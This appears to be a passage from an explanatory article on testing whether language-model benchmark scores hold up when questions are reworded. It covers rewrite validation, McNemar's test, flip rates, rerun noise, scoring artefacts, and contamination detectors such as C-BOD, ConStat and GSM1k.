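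Using several judges is at best a partial remedy. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* adds a second model and treats the items on which the two disagree as a margin of error. This is a sensible way to report doubt, but both models can miss the same errors. A majority vote of Tang and Qu's three judges caught only 11% of the bad English pairs.

**Human comparison.** People see the original beside the rewrite and decide whether the two ask for the same thing. For *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), three annotators compared 480 rewritten computer science problems with the originals, without solving them, and were told to reject a rewrite if they were unsure. They rejected 20 (4.2%), which the researchers removed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine the last three checks: a model judge and an entailment filter, followed by people comparing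 about 1,250 pairs.

Annotators need to be asked whether a rewritten item keeps its answer as well as its meaning. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), annotators judged that 97.8% of rewrites kept the meaning but only 91.7% kept the answer. A team that had asked only about meaning would have estimated that about 2% of items were bad, instead of 8%.

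Sample size also matters. If people check 100 randomly chosen rewrites and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 3%, which would allow a false drop in scores of more than two points. To rule out a share above 1%, they would need to check about 300 rewrites and find no faults.

A more basic limit of comparison is that the original helps the annotator understand the rewrite. "Ladder of necessities" looks like a reasonable synonym for "Hierarchy of needs" when the two are printed side by side, but a person who sees only the rewrite may not know what it refers to.

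The strongest check is to give the rewrites to people who haven't seen the originals, and the originals to a similar group. The drop in score between the two groups includes the effects of wrong stated answers, ambiguous wording and added difficulty. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a drop of 17 points. A model that lost 17 points on the same texts would have shown no more fragility than the people did.

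Human accuracy should be measured with people who did not help select the items. AdvGLUE's reported human accuracy of 85% to 92% comes from comparing one randomly chosen annotator with the majority of the same five annotators who filtered the items. An item stayed in the set only if at least four of the five agreed, so a random annotator will match the majority at least 80% of the time on average, however hard the item would be for anyone else.

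This check is expensive for a benchmark like MMLU because it requires hiring lawyers for the law questions and doctors for the medical ones. Subtracting the drop in human scores from the model's drop can mislead, because people and models may fail on different items. The model's answers to the rewrites that most people got right are more informative, since a wrong stated answer is unlikely to explain the model's failures on those.

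## Measuring the drop and separating it from noise

Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 original items and 83% on rewrites with the same correct answers. The two-point drop could result from the model changing 20 of its answers or 300, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Counting the items that changed

Each rewrite has its own original, so the results fit in a table of pairs. These are invented figures that match the two scores.

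| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 790 | *b* = 60 |
| **Original wrong** | *c* = 40 | 110 |

The 900 pairs with two right or two wrong answers add the same amount to both scores, so the drop depends only on *b* and *c*:

drop = (*b* − *c*) / 1,000 = 2 points

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / 1,000 = 10%

If the rewording made no difference on balance, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how surprising the actual imbalance would then be. Its statistic is:

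(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20² / 100 = 4.0

The statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so coin tosses would produce an imbalance at least this large about 4.6% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the statistic is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 0.057, just over the threshold. Reporting the drop with its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0 to 4 points, is more informative.

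In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact one-sided version of the test, which counts only imbalances in the harmful direction. Here it gives a p-value of 0.028. They were testing whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged it, so only losses mattered. A rewrite can also make items easier, so the two-sided version is usually safer for stress sets.

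Pairing the items removes most of the uncertainty about whether one set happened to be easier. A common mistake is to treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, which would raise the standard error of the drop from 1.0 to 1.6 points and give a p-value of 0.22.

The same two-point drop can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the number of flips.

| *b* | *c* | Drop | Flip rate | Statistic | p-value |
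|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 2% | 20.0 | below 0.001 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 10% | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 160 | 140 | 2 points | 30% | 1.3 | 0.25 |

The number of items a test needs also depends on how many answers flip. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the chance of detecting a real difference depends on its size, the number of items and how often the two sets of answers agree. It adds that researchers often treat an 80% chance as the minimum. If the true drop is 2 points and 10% of items flip, 1,000 items give about an even chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% takes about 2,000 items, or about 4,000 if 20% of items flip. With 100 items and ten flips, at least nine flips would have to be losses for the exact two-sided test to reach significance.

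McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Five rewrites of each of 200 items make 1,000 pairs, but a model that gets one version of an item wrong will often get the others wrong, so the test would exaggerate the evidence. A simple remedy is to average the results for each item's rewrites and then estimate the uncertainty from the 200 averages.

A low p-value makes noise an unlikely explanation for a drop in score, but it gives no evidence about other explanations, such as bad rewrites, which may explain the MMLU drops that Kostić and colleagues found.

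### Flips without any rewriting

Some of a model's answers change between runs even when the questions stay the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark items with identical settings. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word and should, in theory, give identical output. Even so, 1.3% of items changed between right and wrong. With different software or hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. The overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points.

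The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

A flip rate should therefore be compared with the flip rate when the same model is rerun on the original wording. If 10% of items flip after rewording and 2% flip on a rerun, rewording probably explains most of the flips. The comparison is especially important for models that reason at length before answering. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which supposedly harmless changes to the setup shifted such models' accuracy by up to 9%.

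*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs on the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Reducing data noise requires more questions.

A high flip rate doesn't imply a drop in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that store numbers less precisely to save computing power. In one version, 8.7% of items flipped and accuracy stayed the same, while in another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002). They conclude that flip rates are a poor way to detect a worse model. That is right for detecting a fall in accuracy, but someone who needs the same answer every time will also care about the flips.

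### Measures for several wordings

When each item has more than one rewrite, there are several reasonable ways to summarise the results. Here are four invented items, each in five wordings.

| Item | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 | Rewrite 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
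| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model's score on the original wording is 75%. The other measures give quite different pictures of it:

- **Average accuracy over wordings** is the share of all answers that are right, here 11 of 20, or 55%.
- **Majority-vote accuracy** is the share of items for which the most common result is right. A and B qualify, so it is 50%.
- **All-wordings accuracy** is the share of items that the model gets right every time. Only A qualifies, so it is 25%.
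- **At-least-one accuracy** is the share that it gets right in one wording or more. D is the only failure, so it is 75%.
- **Flip rate** is the share of items with both right and wrong answers. B and C have both, so it is 50%, which is always the gap between at-least-one and all-wordings accuracy.

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all wordings, while all-wordings accuracy measures the worst case by counting an item as correct only if the model answers every wording in a fixed set correctly. All-wordings accuracy suits situations where one wrong answer does real harm, but it falls as the number of wordings grows. If a model is 95% accurate on each wording and its errors are independent, its all-wordings accuracy is 90% with two wordings, 74% with six and 29% with 24.

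At-least-one accuracy rises for the same reason. Someone guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but if each item has six wordings, they will answer at least one wording correctly for 82% of items. At-least-one accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows on multiple-choice tests.

Anyone reporting all-wordings accuracy should also give the number of wordings and two reference points. The first is average accuracy, which is the maximum possible and is reached only if the model gets each item either right in every wording or wrong in every wording. The second is the value expected if errors were independent, such as the 74% given above. A result between the two means that the errors cluster on certain items.

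### Small changes in accuracy, many flips

Faghih and colleagues calculated all these measures for 13 models, the newest from 2025. They used two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1 mini generated the rewrites, averaging about eight per GSM8K question.

Average accuracy across wordings was usually within five points of the original score, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Individual answers were much less stable. The original result differed from the majority result for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results.

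Both maximums come from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. GPT-4.1's results differed from the majority for 3% to 14% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and 8% to 30% of its sets contained a conflict.

The 23% figure is for 129 MATH-500 problems. The percentages that Faghih and colleagues report imply that 18 problems went from right to wrong under the majority vote and 12 went from wrong to right. The net drop of 4.7 points is not statistically significant (McNemar's statistic = 1.2, p = 0.27). So the experiment shows that Qwen3 0.6B often changes its answer when the wording changes, but not that rewording lowers its accuracy on average.

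Answers to the factual questions could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some changes did not affect accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on 385 TruthfulQA questions before and after the majority vote, but its result changed on 89 of them. It lost 22 correct answers and gained 22, and the other 45 changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

The overall flip rate can also look low on a hard benchmark because the model has few correct answers to lose. Anyone who relies on those correct answers would want to know what share of them was overturned. GPT-4o got 19.8% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording. The majority vote overturned 32% of those correct answers and corrected 3.6% of the others, for a net drop of 3.4 points.

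The GSM8K results need more caution. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original questions, 89.7% on average over all wordings and 93.6% by majority vote, but it answered every wording correctly for only 70.0% of questions. Faghih and colleagues treat such a gap as evidence that models have knowledge they can't reliably use. If errors were independent across wordings, GPT-4.1 would have answered every wording correctly for only about 36% of questions, so its errors clearly cluster on certain questions.

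The failures may cluster because some of the rewrites are bad. When people compared a sample of the GSM8K rewrites with the originals, they accepted 92.4%. If the other 7.6% are spread evenly across questions, about half of the questions have at least one bad rewrite. That would be more than enough to explain the fall from 94% to 70%. If models usually fail on bad rewrites, it would also be enough to explain the 4.3-point drop in average accuracy.

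Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only rewrites that GPT-5 had also approved. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The share hardly changed for weak models, moving from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. The pattern therefore held for the weak models, but a third to a half of the strong models' disagreements disappeared. Faghih and colleagues take the results as confirmation because the overall pattern survives.

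Their conflict rates are also inconsistent with their other figures. They report a 15% conflict rate for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, but the model answered 94% of the questions correctly in the original wording and only 70% correctly in every wording, so at least 24% of the questions had both right and wrong answers. The all-wordings figures are easier to interpret because their definition is clearer about what they count.

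### Flips caused by irrelevant text

One way to avoid bad rewrites is to leave the question unchanged. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text, made of random, word-like strings of letters, before each question. This text contains nothing misleading, unlike adaptive distractions, which researchers write to promote a wrong option. By default it was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

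They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. For question *i*, the change is:

*Δᵢ* = share of answers right with the text − share right without it

The average of *Δᵢ* is the ordinary change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the absolute values, |*Δᵢ*|, so that gains and losses add up, and called the result instability. Their third measure is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

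Both new measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the text. Two batches of 20 answers will still differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing two batches from the answers given without the text, and subtracted it. These are the adjusted results for six models on MMLU-Pro.

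| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy barely changed because gains and losses of roughly 2.4 points each cancelled out. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have similar accuracy and instability, but GPT-5.4 lost more than it gained and the Gemini model did the opposite.

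The questions are intact, so the stated answers can't have become wrong. The extra text probably didn't make particular questions harder either, because different models should then have lost points on the same ones, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Length isn't the whole explanation, since even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect.

The model's uncertainty was the best predictor of how much its accuracy on a question changed when it was given the text. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text, though the correlation was only 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate answers to measure uncertainty and change. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

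These results are for models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. When GPT-5.4 did a little reasoning, both its instability and its worst losses fell sharply, although raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. Asking the older GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 and its loss in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. The table therefore overstates the problem for anyone who lets these models reason.

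### Does robustness come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task roughly as soon as they are good at it, and that robustness may deserve less attention from researchers. If so, stress-testing a nearly saturated benchmark would be a waste of effort.

The study tested nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 100 items from each of six benchmarks, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered each item under 24 combinations of two prompt templates, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. An item counted as robust only if all 24 outputs were the same. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across the models and benchmarks.

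Part of the relationship between accuracy and robustness follows from how robustness is defined. An item that a model gets right in all 24 configurations counts as robust, so higher accuracy tends to raise robustness. If a model's average accuracy is 97%, it must get at least 28% of the items right in every configuration, however the errors are distributed.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipate this objection and compare their results with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model's chance of being right on each item in each configuration equals its accuracy and is independent of its other answers, so a model with 97% accuracy would have 48% robustness. On the film reviews in IMDb, where all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, the baseline is between 33% and 54%. The models' actual robustness was between 81% and 94%.

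The baseline is too easy to beat because it treats every item as equally difficult, so beating it shows only that errors cluster on certain items. For example, a model that always gets 94% of the reviews right and guesses with a 50% chance of success on the other 6% would have an accuracy of 97% and a robustness of 94%, at the top of the observed range, even though its answers on the hard reviews are random.

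The 92.4% also depends on mixing very different benchmarks. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest to 97% on the easiest, and most of the variation in the data is between benchmarks. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know whether accuracy predicts robustness on that task, and the evidence for that is weaker. On IMDb, the models were within two points of each other in accuracy but differed by as much as 13 points in robustness.

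Two models from the same family differed even more. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of items and gpt-oss-20b on only 56%. With 100 items, a 22-point gap is too large to plausibly be noise. On MMLU, the two models differed by six points in accuracy and 40 points in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention these gaps but consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend.

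An earlier benchmark of questions about tables measured robustness by how little a model's score on an item varied. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 4% of the time but had a robustness score of 63%, the highest of 14 models. A model that is almost always wrong has a very stable score. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness on those questions works out to about −0.1.

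A model can also become less stable as further training raises its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared the basic version of Gemma 4 12B with the version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. With this training, the model's MMLU score rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its instability under irrelevant text rose from 6.7 to 8.4, and its loss in the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

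Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out rewrites chosen to make models fail, and they say their conclusion may not extend to such rewrites. It clearly didn't in the past, when TextFooler's word replacements brought BERT's score on SNLI close to zero. The study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also provides little evidence about rewording in general, because they used only two prompt templates and never rewrote the items themselves.

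Faghih and colleagues found that larger and more accurate Qwen3 models changed their answers less often, so a model that does a task very well will probably handle ordinary changes of format. But two models with the same accuracy can differ a lot in robustness, so robustness still has to be measured directly.

### When the scoring causes the flips

Sometimes the model gives the same answer to both wordings, but the scoring program marks one reply wrong. Suppose the program looks for a letter after the word "Answer". If a new prompt leads the model to write "It falls because of gravity", the program finds no letter and marks the correct reply wrong.

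Another common method is to calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. Those probabilities depend on the format as well as on what the model has learned.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They had seven models answer questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the format of the options but not the questions. They scored the answers with the usual programs and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the benchmark's answer.

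On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B got between 25% and 90% right depending on the template when it was scored by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge read its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable. The average correlation between the rankings under two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, although with only four models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers its correlation with an identical ranking from 1 to 0.8.

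There are alternatives to a language-model judge. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary program already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) keeps the probability method but scores each option using the most probable of several phrasings. This raised the probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts, so it didn't favour the wrong ones.

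Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Their results support this for overall scores but not for individual answers. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had the same result under every template, and the figure was 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because people graded the answers, rigid scoring can't explain why results varied on the other 27%.

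GPT-4.1 mini had the highest consistency, 88% on SimpleQA, but much of that must come from getting the same questions wrong every time, because it answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues.

Checking for this problem takes little work. Researchers can save the full replies, count how many the program couldn't parse for the originals and for the rewrites, and read a sample of the flips. If the unparsed replies come mostly from one set, the drop is at least partly an artefact.

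### Recent frontier models

There is little evidence on the strongest models of 2026, and most studies measure something slightly different from rewording a benchmark question. *Brittlebench*, which provides some of the most direct evidence, reports that paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning but hardly affected that of Claude Opus 4.5.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. With so few pairs, the true rate of matching verdicts could be about 20 points lower.

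In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied considerably between models, and the newest were only modestly less sensitive.

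Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail some tasks and pass others, those changes can cancel out in the ratio. The cap also biases the score downward because it removes chance gains but not chance losses, so a model unaffected by paraphrasing would score slightly below 1 on average. One of their two benchmarks has only 26 tasks, so chance differences could be substantial. The agents also often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on an identical rerun, so some of the failures on paraphrased instructions would probably have happened with the original instructions too.

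The largest effects come from rewrites that change the logical form of a question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions with four reworded versions of each. One question states that if it is raining, then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version changes the rule to "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The double-negation version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, and the answer to all three is yes.

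In the last three columns below, a model gets credit only if it answers both the original and the reworded version correctly.

| Model | Original | All five versions | Passive voice | Double negation | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
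| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 84.6% | 72.4% |

GPT-5.4 mini and o4-mini are almost equally accurate on the original questions but 37 points apart when all five versions must be answered correctly, which is another reason not to infer robustness from accuracy. Five versions give a model more chances to make a mistake, but this effect is too small to explain GPT-5.4's result. If it answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for about 95% of questions. The actual figure is 86.6%, so some of the versions must be harder for it than the originals. They may be harder for people too, since stacked negations confuse most readers, but Gu and Chen give no human scores.

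GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning in these tests. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini's score on all five versions rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 86.6% because two large changes cancelled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations and fell from 92% to 20% on questions with words like "all" and "some".

In that second group, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and Gu and Chen count all 119 as mistakes. Some may be defensible. If a question involves inferring "some A are B" from "all A are B", the inference fails in modern logic when there are no As, and a model that reasons longer is more likely to consider that case.

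## Finding the cause of a drop

A significant drop on reworded items is unlikely to be noise, but it still has four possible causes. The rewording may have removed a shortcut the model relied on, removed wording it had memorised, made the items harder, or made some of the stated answers wrong. Only the first two mean that the original score was inflated. McNemar's test can't distinguish between the four causes, because in each case the items the model newly gets wrong outnumber those it newly gets right.

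### C-BOD: every significant drop as overfitting

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, go straight from a significant drop to a diagnosis. Their method, C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), has four steps:

1. A language model rewords every question but leaves the answer options alone. Its temperature, which they call µ, controls how freely it rewords.
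2. The tested model answers both versions.
3. McNemar's test compares the losses with the gains.
4. If the difference is significant and favours the original, C-BOD labels the model as overfitted, meaning that it relies on the benchmark's particular wording.

Researchers made two reworded versions of MMLU, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku (µ = 0.5) and one with DeepSeek-V3 (µ = 1.0), and tested 27 open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. On average, models lost 2.15% of their original score on the first version and 1.87% on the second. The drops are smaller in percentage points. Gemma 27B, for example, got 356 fewer questions right on the first version, which is 3.45% of its original correct answers but 2.5 percentage points. Based on the published counts, the average drops across all 27 models were about 1.4 and 1.2 points.

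C-BOD labelled 22 of the 27 models as overfitted on the first version and 20 on the second. With about 14,000 questions, a very small drop is enough for this label. Gemma 2B received it after losing 0.9 points.

Larger models tended to have larger drops. On the first version, the fitted trend rises from a relative drop of 1.3% at one billion parameters to 3.3% at 27 billion, although the largest single drop, 4.6%, was in a model with 1.5 billion. Cohen-Inger and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing.

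As with the synonym version of MMLU, harder or faulty wording would produce the same pattern, because weak models already score close to guessing and can't drop much further. On the original questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 28.1%, about three points above guessing, and Gemma 27B scored 73.2%. Suppose that 3% of the rewrites are too garbled to answer and that no model is overfitted. By the false-drop formula, Llama 1B would lose 0.1 points and Gemma 27B would lose 1.4. Those losses are 0.3% and 2.0% of their original scores, so dividing by the original score doesn't remove the pattern.

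The researchers checked their rewrites with a reasoning model from OpenAI, which flagged 1% to 2% as faulty, and people reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU questions. But a rewrite can be harder without being faulty, and the researchers instructed the rewording model not to improve clarity, so any change in difficulty was probably an increase. One rewrite changed "When did the first Jaina temples appear?" to "At what point in time were the initial Jaina temples established?" In one mathematics question, the rewrite dropped the words "the reciprocal of", which changes the equation.

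Two of their other results fit the overfitting explanation badly. They also reworded GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they argue is too new for overfitting to affect much yet. Gemma 7B still lost 4.9 points on GPQA and only 0.9 on MMLU, even though the GPQA rewrites stayed closer to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity. If rewording lowers a model's score by about five points on a benchmark it hasn't overfitted, a one-point drop on another benchmark is poor evidence of overfitting.

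The trend with size also doesn't hold among the five GPT models tested. GPT-5-mini had the highest original score (90.6%) and the smallest relative drop (2.4%), while GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% and dropped by 3.5%. Newer models may be less overfitted or better at handling clumsily worded questions.

A smaller experiment has the same problem. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B reword about 600 school science questions for each other. Both models lost 6 to 10 points, several times what they lost in C-BOD. But the two studies used different benchmarks and different rewording models, and a model with 7 billion parameters is not very good at rewording text. Navarro Carranza found that some rewrites added or left out information, and notes that the study did not check for contamination.

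Memorisation also doesn't explain why rewording corrects some wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues cite these corrections to argue that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

### ConStat: the drop compared with other models

Harder wording might explain a drop, and one way to check is to measure how much harder the new wording is for other models. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) builds a test on this idea. It defines contamination by its effect on scores instead of by exposure to test items. A model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than expected from its score on a similar reference benchmark and other models' scores on both. This definition covers inflation from any source, including a developer's choice of the model version that scores best on the benchmark.

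The expected score comes from a set of reference models, in these steps:

1. Run the reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 from well-known developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs. Call it *H*. It converts a score on the reference benchmark into the equivalent score on the original.
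4. Apply *H* to the tested model's reference score to get its expected original score.
5. Subtract the expected score from the measured one:

excess = original score − *H*(reference score)

6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and items, to see how uncertain the excess is.

Here are five invented reference models.

| Rank | 1st (lowest) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
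| Reference benchmark | 35% | 48% | 60% | 71% | 82% |
| Original benchmark | 18% | 27% | 37% | 52% | 66% |

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which matches the third-ranked score there. The prediction for the original benchmark is therefore the third-ranked score there, 37%. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so the excess is 72 − 37 = 35 points.

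The simple drop would have been 72 − 60 = 12 points, which understates the inflation because the reference benchmark is much easier than the original. If the reference benchmark were harder than the original, the simple drop would overstate the inflation.

This answers most of the objections to C-BOD. If a rewording makes questions harder, or makes some of the stated answers wrong, the reference models lose points too and the curve shifts to reflect that. The curve can also bend to account for strong models having more points to lose. Gemma 27B's 2.5-point loss then counts against it only if it lost more than other models with similar scores.

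Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination, according to which new items the high score fails to carry over to.

| Type | Reference benchmark | Example for GSM8K | What a large excess suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items, reworded | Problems reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same kind | New problems by GPT-4 Turbo | The model knows those items, in any wording |
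| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | MathQA | The model does well on this benchmark but less well on the task in general |

Dekoninck and colleagues consider the first type the worst and the last the mildest. The last is also the hardest to interpret, because two benchmarks always differ in other ways. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA. They suspect the answer format caused this, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required it to name an option immediately.

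ConStat was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 that were deliberately contaminated by training on half of a benchmark's items, in the original wording or reworded. Of the resulting models, 61 were kept. ConStat detected syntax-specific contamination in 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording, and sample-specific contamination in 98.4% of all 61. The best rival method detected 84.8% and 70.5% respectively, even with its threshold tuned on items known to be clean, which nobody has in practice. ConStat's estimates of how much contamination inflated scores also closely matched the true figures, which were calculated using the unused half of each benchmark (*r*² = 0.94).

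These rates are for models that were deliberately and often heavily contaminated. The one model that the sample-specific test missed had its score inflated by about 5 points, so the method is less dependable for small effects. The rates also don't show how often the method wrongly flags a clean model.

When each of the 20 reference models was tested against the others, none showed significant syntax-specific contamination, meaning an unusual loss on reworded questions. Five results showed significant sample-specific contamination, meaning an unusual loss on new questions, with estimated excesses of 3 to 8 points. The largest was 8.3 points, for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where it scored 39.0%. The rewording result contrasts sharply with C-BOD's findings for most of its models, but the two are compatible because ConStat used at most 2,000 items per benchmark and could easily miss an excess of one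 or two points.

ConStat's main weakness is that it compares each model with reference models that may have memorised the benchmark too. If all the reference models have memorised MMLU to a similar degree, they all lose points on new questions, and the loss shows up in the curve as a difference in difficulty. ConStat can therefore show that one model's score is more inflated than others', but not that every model's score is sound. This is enough for comparing models, which Dekoninck and colleagues regard as the main use of benchmarks.

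### New items written to match the old ones

Measuring score inflation in points without reference models requires new items that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned such a set for GSM8K and called it GSM1k. In a typical GSM8K problem, James sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the price per share at which he could sell them to make $24 in total.

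Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one needing the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for models, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size. They paid the writers and checkers about $180,000.

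The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the drops, because fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, and several Claude models also did slightly better on the new set.

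Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have kept test items away from that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

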